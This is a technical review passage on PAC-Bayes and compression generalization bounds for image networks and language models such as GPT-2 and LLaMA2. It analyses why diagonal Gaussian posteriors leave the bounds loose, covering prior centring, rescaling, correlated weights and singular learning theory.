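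Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. This is a valid prior because it uses none of the CIFAR-10 labels. However, the bound's complexity term then counts only what the network learned from CIFAR-10, not what it learned from ImageNet.

The lowest CIFAR-10 test-error bound in 2026 came from *Escaping Parameter Space*, which uses the network's internal representation of the images instead of a distribution over the weights. It obtains a bound of 12.4% for an unmodified 50-layer network and 13.0% for an 18-layer network. Earlier that year, Bazinet and colleagues obtained 17.36% for the same 18-layer architecture.

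On MNIST, the method's best bound is 2.6%, which is weaker than the learned-prior results but applies to an ordinary network with fixed weights. On CIFAR-100, its best bound is 44.6%, about the same as the 44.4% that Lotfi and colleagues obtained for a quantized network with a learned prior. The method still fails on some networks, such as fully connected ones on CIFAR-10, where the bound exceeds 95% while the actual test error is 44%.

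### Language models

The theorem does not directly apply to language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), because tokens in a document depend on one another and the log loss has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) solved the dependence problem by treating whole documents as the independent examples. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this gives every token a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss on each token is at most $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits.

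GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, was trained in a heavily restricted form that could be compressed to a short file. The bound on its test loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing, and the bound on how often its first choice of token was wrong was 96.4%. Both bounds are non-vacuous, but the compressed model was poor. Its loss on validation text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2 small, and its output was often ungrammatical.

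Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents as data points, which made $n$ much larger. Their theorem allows each token to depend on the ones before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens of text, they could compute bounds for publicly available versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models, rounded to 2 bits per weight, without retraining them. The last column below gives the size penalty in the top-1 bound, estimated from the square-root formula assuming exactly 2 bits per weight.

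| Model | Bits per token | Top-1 error | Size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% | 6 points |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% | 9 points |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% | 20 points |

The largest model fits the text best but has the worst bound, because its file is ten times as long as the smallest model's. For a given number of bits per weight, the penalty depends only on the number of tokens per weight, which is about 170 for the 7B model and 17 for the 70B model.

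The guarantee also covers only new draws of the next tokens for the contexts in the sampled text. A model could satisfy it and still do badly on new kinds of contexts. Lotfi and colleagues answer that many contexts have several plausible continuations, so memorizing the one that occurred would not be enough. They also approximated the quantity in their theorem for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found that it closely tracked accuracy on other tasks.

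*Requential Coding* (2026) removes the disadvantage of large models, at least in its own experiments. It replaces rounding with a much shorter code for models trained on self-generated data. With the training text held at 2 billion tokens, both its bounds and the models' actual test loss improve as the models grow. Bounds from rounded weights remain competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text. Requential coding looks like the strongest approach for models with a typical ratio of size to training data.

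Two other papers from 2026 extend compression bounds beyond pretraining. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* treats the pretrained model as given and encodes only the change to its weights during reinforcement learning. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* bounds the errors of language models that grade other outputs. It uses a version of Catoni's bound in which one can choose the adjustable parameter after seeing the data, without a union bound.

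None of these language-model bounds needs a diagonal Gaussian posterior. Their KL divergence is the length of a file or message, as in an ordinary two-part code.

### The certified network and the trained one

Most of these guarantees apply to a noisy or compressed version of the trained network rather than the trained network itself. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) lists this among the main obstacles to using PAC-Bayes bounds in practice, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) aims to avoid it.

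After minimizing the bound on real labels, Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 networks from the posterior and measured each one's distance from the posterior mean, in units of the posterior's spread. The originally trained network was closer to the mean than any of them, so ordinary training had ended inside a large region of networks that mostly classify well.

That supports their working hypothesis that gradient descent finds good solutions only when many nearly equally good ones surround them. But the bound doesn't explain how training finds these solutions. It also doesn't reflect the trained network's lower test error, which was 1.8% in the first experiment, compared with 3.4% for its noisy version.

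Lotfi and colleagues (2022) obtained similar bounds whether they trained networks on small batches or on the full data set at every step. The MNIST bound was 11.6% with small batches and 11.2% with full batches, and the CIFAR-10 bound for an 18-layer network was 74.7% with small batches and 75.3% with full ones. The randomness of small batches is a popular explanation for why training finds solutions that generalize, but these results suggest it isn't necessary for finding a compressible solution, at least when training stays within a low-dimensional subspace.

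These bounds depend on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had a better bound than a fully connected one with the same number of weights. Shuffling the pixels removed this advantage, and shuffling the labels made every bound vacuous.

*Position* (2025), an audit of measures that researchers use to explain generalization, is more sceptical of these compression bounds. Ordinary networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, while the compressed ones make many training errors. The MNIST bound, for example, implies a training error of 4%. The bound may therefore mainly measure how good the compression scheme is.

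The audit also found that the KL divergence stayed almost flat as the training set grew, although a good measure should reflect how the learning problem changes with more data. This second criticism is weaker, because a flat KL divergence could mean that the network has already learned the main regularities, as in Achille and Soatto's experiments with real labels. But it could equally mean that the size of the random slice fixes the length of the file, whatever the labels are.

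## Experiments and analyses on why the bounds are loose

On CIFAR-10 the variational code was about twice as long as the prequential code, and on MNIST more than five times as long, even though training minimized the variational length directly. Blier and Ollivier named three possible causes. Training may have stopped short of the best diagonal Gaussian. The best diagonal Gaussian may be a poor match for the exact posterior. Or the Bayesian code, which no variational code can beat, may itself be long. If $q^*$ is the best diagonal Gaussian, the code length is the sum of three corresponding parts:

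$$L_{\text{var}}(q)=L_{\text{Bayes}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q^*\,\|\,p(\theta\mid x_{1:n},y_{1:n})\big)+\big[L_{\text{var}}(q)-L_{\text{var}}(q^*)\big].$$

Experiments measure only the total, because nobody can compute $L_{\text{Bayes}}$ for a real network. There is some reason to suspect it, though. By the chain rule of probability,

$$L_{\text{Bayes}}=-\sum_{i=1}^n\log_2p(y_i\mid x_{1:i},y_{1:i-1}),$$

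so the Bayesian code also predicts each label from the earlier ones, using an average over networks instead of a single trained one. If that average predicts badly after few labels, the code gets longer, just as the prequential code did when a large network started too early. Blier and Ollivier also mention that Bayesian model selection is known to be conservative, meaning that it tends to prefer models that are too simple.

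Classical theory gives no warning of such a gap. If the data come from a model with $d$ parameters, and enough data would determine all of them, then the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all have length

$$nH+\tfrac d2\log_2n+O(1),$$

where $H$ is the average uncertainty in bits about a label once its input is known. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, so there is no reason to expect the three codes to agree.

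Blier and Ollivier did not expect the prior to be a key factor. They had tested priors of different widths and forms, and they pointed out that Gaussian starting weights and weight decay, which acts like a Gaussian prior, are common in networks that work well. But they did not report moving the prior's centre from zero to the starting weights.

### Moving the centre of the prior

In Pitas's experiments, the centre of the prior mattered most. Dziugaite and Roy obtained their non-vacuous bounds by centring the prior on the random initial weights, training the posterior means and variances, and merging the ten digits into two classes. Their results don't show how much each choice contributed. Pitas separated some of these effects by keeping the posterior mean at the trained weights $w$ and comparing three pairs of distributions.

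| Prior | Posterior | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| $N(0,\lambda I)$ | $N(w,\lambda I)$ | Starting point for the comparison |
| $N(w_0,\lambda I)$ | $N(w,\lambda I)$ | The prior moves to the initial weights |
| $N(w_0,\lambda I)$ | $N(w,\mathrm{diag}(s))$ | Each weight gets its own learned variance |

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with its original ten classes and with the classes merged into five or two. Every training set had 50,000 images. The networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 300 units for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10.

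A single bound is a poor basis for comparison, because a method can trade higher training error for a lower KL divergence. Pitas therefore computed many bounds per method, varying $\lambda$ and the weight on the KL divergence, and plotted the complexity penalty against the training error. The best trade-offs form a curve for each method. A bound is vacuous if the two quantities add up to more than 1. A star marks the point that the test set implies, which shows how far each curve is from the best possible bound.

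On all three versions of MNIST, moving the prior to the initial weights turned vacuous bounds into non-vacuous ones. Learning a separate variance for every weight gave little or no further improvement. On CIFAR-10, every bound was vacuous, even with two classes. One explanation Pitas offers is that the CIFAR-10 networks had overfitted heavily, so even the best possible bound would have been high.

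The KL formula explains the MNIST result. When prior and posterior have the same variance, the terms for precision cancel and only the distance between the means is left:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\lambda}.$$

With a prior centred at zero, $\|w\|^2$ replaces $\|w-w_0\|^2$, so the bound also penalizes the random initial weights. The non-vacuous bounds were therefore possible because training moved the weights only a short distance and the network tolerated enough noise to allow a fairly large $\lambda$.

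The quadratic model of the loss also suggests why separate variances help so little. With the shared variance $\lambda$, noise in a weight of curvature $h$ adds $\tfrac12nh\lambda$ nats to the code length of the labels. The best separate variance reduces this to $\tfrac12\ln(1+nh\lambda)$ nats, including its KL divergence. If $nh\lambda=0.3$, the total falls only from 0.15 to 0.13 nats. If $nh\lambda=3$, it falls from 1.5 to 0.69. But $\lambda$ has to be small enough for the network to work with noise in all its weights, so $nh\lambda$ is probably nearer 0.3 than 3 for most of them.

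So Blier and Ollivier were probably right about the width of the prior, but their tests do not rule out an effect from its centre. That effect may be smaller for their code lengths than for these bounds, because they also trained the means and kept the prior centred at zero. A weight that the network didn't need could therefore return to zero and add nothing to the code length. Pitas kept the means fixed, which prevented this. For the same reason, we can't tell from the ablation how much Dziugaite and Roy gained by training the means.

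### How much training leaves unused

Pitas learned the variances with Flipout, a method that reduces noise in the gradients, over five passes through the data, and more passes made no difference. To check whether training had found the best variances, Pitas also computed them directly from the formula for the optimal posterior variance. The formula needs the curvature of every weight, which one can estimate as follows:

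1. For each training image, draw a label at random from the trained network's own predicted probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of that label's log probability with respect to every weight.
3. Square each entry of the gradient and average over the images.

On MNIST, the bounds were 5 to 10% tighter with the computed variances than with the learned ones. Both posteriors are diagonal Gaussians with the same means, so this part of the looseness came from training. The CIFAR-10 bounds remained vacuous.

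Next, Pitas gave every weight its own prior variance as well, chosen together with the posterior variance. With a KL weight of 1, the best pair for one weight is

$$\frac1s=\frac n2\left[\sqrt{h^2+\frac{4h}{n(w-w_0)^2}}+h\right],\qquad
\frac1\lambda=\frac n2\left[\sqrt{h^2+\frac{4h}{n(w-w_0)^2}}-h\right].$$

The difference between the two is $nh$, as the formula for the posterior variance requires. This prior depends on the training labels, so the result isn't a valid bound, but it shows the best that diagonal variances could achieve with these means. It improved the MNIST bounds by another 5 to 10%, but they were still far from tight, and all the CIFAR-10 bounds were still vacuous. Pitas took this as evidence that the diagonal form itself keeps the bounds loose. The evidence is good for the networks tested, but only with the means fixed. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got far lower bounds by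 training the prior mean on part of the data.

#### Rescaling the hidden units

Training can also miss possible reductions in the KL divergence, because rescaling a ReLU unit changes the KL divergence but not the predictions. For a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both like the weight in the running example, the total KL divergence is 4.6 nats. Multiplying the incoming weight by $a=10$ and dividing the outgoing weight by $a$ raises the total to 213 nats without changing the distribution over predictions.

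Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, search for the factors that make the KL divergence smallest. For one unit with $k_{\text{in}}$ incoming and $k_{\text{out}}$ outgoing weights, let $C$ be the sum of $w^2+s$ over the incoming weights and $A$ the same sum over the outgoing ones. With a prior centred at zero, the part of the KL divergence that depends on $a$ is

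$$\frac12\left[\frac1\lambda\left(a^2C+\frac A{a^2}\right)-(k_{\text{in}}-k_{\text{out}})\ln a^2\right].$$

If the unit has equally many incoming and outgoing weights, the best factor is $a=(A/C)^{1/4}$, which makes the two sums equal. Rescaling one unit changes the best factor for its neighbours, so the algorithm goes through the units repeatedly. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that it converges to the single best set of factors when the prior has mean zero.

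This rescaling can be done after training because the PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior at once. On fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million, it typically made the KL divergence about four times smaller. The bound roughly halved, as expected, since these bounds depend roughly on the square root of the KL divergence. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous.

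A rescaled diagonal Gaussian is still a diagonal Gaussian, so fully successful training would already have found it. But Rouchouse and colleagues did not learn the variances. In their MNIST experiments, every weight had a posterior standard deviation of 0.03 and a prior standard deviation of 1, which alone adds 3 nats per weight to the KL divergence.

A rough calculation suggests that much of the gain from rescaling came from correcting a poorly chosen prior variance. Suppose a hidden unit has 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, and the squared means in each group sum to 1. Rescaling reduces the unit's KL divergence from about 2,390 to 410 nats, mainly because it widens the noise on the incoming weights. Choosing the best shared prior variance alone would reduce it to 530. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, rescaling would probably improve the bound by much less than a factor of two.

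The gain from rescaling may also be smaller for a prior centred on the initial weights, which Pitas found far better than one centred at zero. If training stays close to the initial weights, there is less imbalance relative to the prior for rescaling to correct. The convergence proof also doesn't cover this prior.

#### Accurate predictions and short codes

Shen and colleagues showed with GPT-2 and large image classifiers that large networks with diagonal Gaussian posteriors can predict well despite noisy gradients.

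However, a network can predict well and still have a long code. If the posterior of every weight is a hundred times narrower than the prior, the noise may be too small to affect accuracy, yet each weight has a KL divergence of at least 4.1 nats. For a network with 124 million weights, this comes to more than 700 Mbits. A KL weight below 1 favours such solutions because the KL divergence then counts for less in the training objective than in the code length. In Pitas's MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, the KL weight ranged from 0.2 to 1. Testing whether better optimizers have closed the gap would require training with a KL weight of 1 and comparing the code length, rather than the accuracy, with that of a prequential code on the same network.

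Training can fail to find much shorter codes, as it did in the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues. That experiment used Gaussian mixtures, which are harder to train than single Gaussians, so the gap between the code that training finds and the shortest one may be much smaller for image networks.

### Shapes that a diagonal Gaussian cannot follow

A diagonal Gaussian can't match every posterior, even with perfect training. Four small examples with two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, show how much the shape of the loss matters. Each has 60,000 training labels and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The lengths are in nats and include the KL divergence and the worsened fit to the labels.

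| Average loss | Bayesian code | Best diagonal Gaussian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$ | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2$ | 5.8 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| $\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$, with $\theta_1>0$ | 7.3 | 12.0 | 4.7 |
| $\tfrac12\theta_1^2\theta_2^2$ | 3.9 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

In the top row the weights act separately and the diagonal form loses nothing.

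#### Correlated weights

The loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2$ arises when two weights multiply inputs that always have the same value. The loss depends only on their sum, so the exact posterior is a long, narrow ridge along which one weight rises as the other falls. A diagonal Gaussian can't represent this correlation, so it has to be narrow in both weights. With 300 such weights instead of two, the Bayesian code takes 8.4 nats, while the best diagonal Gaussian takes 1,650.

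Neighbouring pixels in an image are often similar, so real networks probably have some of this loss. Pitas measured part of it by allowing correlations among the weights that feed into the same unit. The curvature for these weights is approximately the average of $aa^\top$ over the training images, where the vector $a$ contains the layer's inputs. If two inputs are usually large together, the corresponding entry of this matrix is large, and the posterior correlates their weights. All units in a layer share the matrix, which keeps the calculation manageable, although each MNIST experiment still took 25 to 33 hours.

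For MNIST networks with medium to low training error, these correlations improved the bound by 8.2% with ten classes, 7.5% with five and 4.4% with two. These gains are over the best diagonal bound, which is invalid because Pitas fitted its prior variances to the training data. The bound with correlations is valid and was still tighter. But the gains are much smaller than in the toy example with 300 identical inputs. Either real inputs are much less redundant, or most of the looseness comes from ignoring correlations between different units and layers, which this experiment also left out.

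A full covariance matrix would include all the correlations between weights, but for the MNIST network it would have about 54 billion separate entries. Pitas also needed 10,000 to 100,000 posterior samples in total to estimate the training error at around a hundred settings, so sampling had to be fast. These constraints ruled out several richer posteriors.

#### Symmetries that remain after rescaling

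The loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$ describes a ReLU unit that should pass a positive input on unchanged. Any pair of positive weights with product 1 does this, so the best solutions form a curve. With the best rescaling, the posterior mean is near $(1,1)$, but a diagonal Gaussian still covers only a short piece of the curve and loses 4.7 nats.

Rouchouse and colleagues describe how to avoid this loss in theory. One replaces the weights with quantities that rescaling doesn't change: the product of the weights along every path from an input to an output, together with the signs of the weights. The network's predictions depend only on these quantities. Passing two distributions through the same function can't increase the KL divergence between them, an inequality known as the data processing inequality. This gives

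$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{paths}}\le\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rescaled}}\le\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

and a PAC-Bayes bound is valid with any of the three. Unfortunately, a product of Gaussians isn't Gaussian, and paths that share a weight are not independent, so the smallest of the three has no usable formula. Rouchouse and colleagues could compute only the rescaled version.

#### Flat regions that are not ellipsoids

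Curvature may not describe the region of low loss at all. The loss $\tfrac12\theta_1^2\theta_2^2$ is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best solutions form a cross. At the centre, every second derivative is zero, but moving both weights away from zero still increases the loss. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, studies such models, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

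*Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses the theory to find the length of a two-part code. Shorter codewords go to predictions that a larger volume of weight space can produce, up to a small error $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume is approximately proportional to

$$\epsilon^{c}\left(\ln\frac1\epsilon\right)^{k-1}.$$

The number $c$ is the learning coefficient. It measures how quickly the volume disappears, and the whole number $k$ is its multiplicity. With $n$ examples, the right tolerance is of order $1/n$, because a finer description would distinguish between models that the data cannot tell apart. The code is then longer than one based on the true distribution by

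$$c\ln n-(k-1)\ln\ln n+O(1)\ \text{nats}.$$

In a classical model with $d$ parameters, $c=d/2$ and $k=1$, which gives the usual rule of $\tfrac12\ln n$ nats per parameter. With redundant parameters, $c$ can be much smaller. The theorem applies to independent examples from a distribution that the model can represent exactly, in the limit of large $n$.

The theorem doesn't concern diagonal Gaussians, but the two-weight examples allow a comparison. The constant $c$ is $1$ when the weights act separately and $\tfrac12$ in the other three examples. Of those three, the best diagonal Gaussian achieves the rate of $\tfrac12\ln n$ only for the cross. For the ridge and the curve, its code grows as $\ln n$, twice as fast as necessary. The arms of the cross lie along the weight axes, where a diagonal Gaussian can be wide in at least one direction, and the remaining gap grows only as $\ln\ln n$. So a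 flat region with an unusual shape doesn't necessarily make the code much longer than it needs to be, but flat directions that cut across the axes add more to its length. Nobody has measured which kind dominates in the networks behind the published code lengths.

There is evidence that the learning coefficient is related to compression in practice. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* estimates the coefficient for the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights, and compares the estimates with how coarsely one can round the weights before the loss rises by a set amount. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress, and the relationship was close to linear over much of training. The true learning coefficients of such large models are unknown, so the comparison tests the estimates as much as the theory.

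### Depth and width

Noise in an early layer passes through all the later ones, which may amplify it. A known inequality, which Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, take as their starting point, limits the effect. Suppose a ReLU network has $D$ layers with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_D$, the noise in layer $l$ is $U_l$, and no input vector is longer than $R$. Write $\|W\|$ for the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If $\|U_l\|\le\|W_l\|/D$ in every layer, the output changes by at most

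$$eR\left(\prod_{l=1}^D\|W_l\|\right)\sum_{l=1}^D\frac{\|U_l\|}{\|W_l\|},$$

where $e\approx2.718$. Ten layers that each stretch vectors by up to a factor of 2 give a product of 1,024. If the network really were that sensitive, every extra layer would require noise half as wide, which adds about one bit to the KL divergence of every weight. But the inequality gives only a worst case. Random noise rarely points in the direction that every layer stretches most, so real networks may tolerate far more.

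*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that, for layers of width $m$, the noise must shrink at least as fast as $m^{-(D-1)}$, so that the KL divergence grows as $d\,D\ln m$. The proof doesn't support this claim, because it uses a sensitivity of $m^{D-1}$, which doesn't follow from its assumption that no layer stretches vectors by more than a constant factor.

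The paper's own MNIST measurements also contradict the claim. Vashishtha looked for the widest noise that lowered accuracy by at most 3%. According to the claim, this noise should have been more than 400,000 times narrower for a four-layer network of width 384 than for a two-layer network of width 128. It was 0.048 for both, and for all three convolutional networks.

The number of weights explains the results much better. The weight-space bounds rose from 45% for a linear classifier with 7,850 weights to 947% for a convolutional network with 4.2 million. With a prior standard deviation of 1, noise of 0.048 gives each weight a KL divergence of 2.54 nats, or 10.7 million nats for the largest network. The square-root bound for 60,000 images then contains a penalty of 943%, nearly all of the reported 947%. A narrower prior would remove most of this penalty. The paper's proposed replacement, a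 bound of about 9% that doesn't depend on the number of weights, isn't valid. Its derivation divides the data space into cells before computing a KL divergence, which can only lower the divergence, but the theorem needs an upper bound on it.

Width may create a different problem for diagonal Gaussians. The posterior can always equal the prior, so the best variational code is never longer than the average code for the labels under weights drawn from the prior. This limits the total KL divergence regardless of the number of weights, so the average weight's posterior in a very wide network must stay close to its prior.

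This doesn't prove that the predictions also return to those of the prior, because many tiny changes can add up to a large one. But it is consistent with Blier and Ollivier's finding that small networks gave the shortest variational codes. Each extra weight adds noise, and removing that noise increases the KL divergence. The prequential code has no such KL term, and it was shorter for large networks.

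### Posteriors with correlated noise

Yi and colleagues replace equal, independent noise with noise matched to the network's sensitivity. For each layer, they specify a matrix that measures how much the output changes when the weights move in different directions. They then find the Gaussian that minimizes the KL divergence while keeping the change in the output below a set margin. A diagonal matrix gives the weights different variances, while other structures produce correlations, including patterns suited to convolutional layers. The resulting bounds include several earlier ones as special cases and are comparable to or tighter than them. Like the earlier bounds, they mainly show the dependence on depth, width and the size of the weights, rather than giving the lowest figure for a particular network.

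A low-rank posterior correlates the weights and also reduces their number. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each $m\times m'$ weight matrix as

$$W=AB^\top,$$

where $A$ has $m$ rows, $B$ has $m'$ rows, and both have only $r$ columns. They give the entries of $A$ and $B$ a diagonal Gaussian posterior. A $300\times300$ matrix has 90,000 weights, but with $r=10$ the two factors have only 6,000 entries. Two weights in the same row of $W$ depend on the same row of $A$, so their noise is generally correlated even though all the entries of $A$ and $B$ are independent.

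The prior has to change as well. An ordinary Gaussian prior over the whole matrix gives probability zero to the set of matrices with rank at most $r$, so the KL divergence from it would be infinite. Toure and Stephens therefore place the prior on the factors. If each entry has about the same KL divergence in both methods, the square-root penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound shrinks by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(m+m')}{mm'}}.$$

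For a $64\times256$ matrix with $r=11$, the factor is 0.46. However, the matrices $A$ and $B$ have their own symmetry. Multiplying $A$ by an invertible $r\times r$ matrix and $B$ by the transpose of its inverse leaves $W$ unchanged, so a KL divergence computed on $A$ and $B$ can still include a contribution from differences that don't affect the predictions.

Toure and Stephens computed the bound for a recurrent network that forecasts air pollution in Beijing. The bound was non-vacuous only for ranks below about 11, and the full-rank version was always vacuous. The network they preferred, whose forecasts they report, used ranks of 14 and 20, so its bound was vacuous.

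The effect of low rank on predictions also varied between tasks. In classifying film reviews, a low-rank Transformer with 1.5 million trainable parameters had an accuracy of 80.6% and a test log loss of 0.527 nats, compared with 75.2% and 0.552 nats for a full-rank model with diagonal Gaussian weights and 19.8 million parameters. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the low-rank network had a higher log loss than the full-rank one, 0.433 against 0.401 nats.

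These comparisons can't show whether the low-rank form gives shorter codes. Toure and Stephens recommend starting with a KL weight based on the training set size or the number of batches, then tuning it on validation performance. When the KL weight differs from 1, training no longer minimizes the code length.
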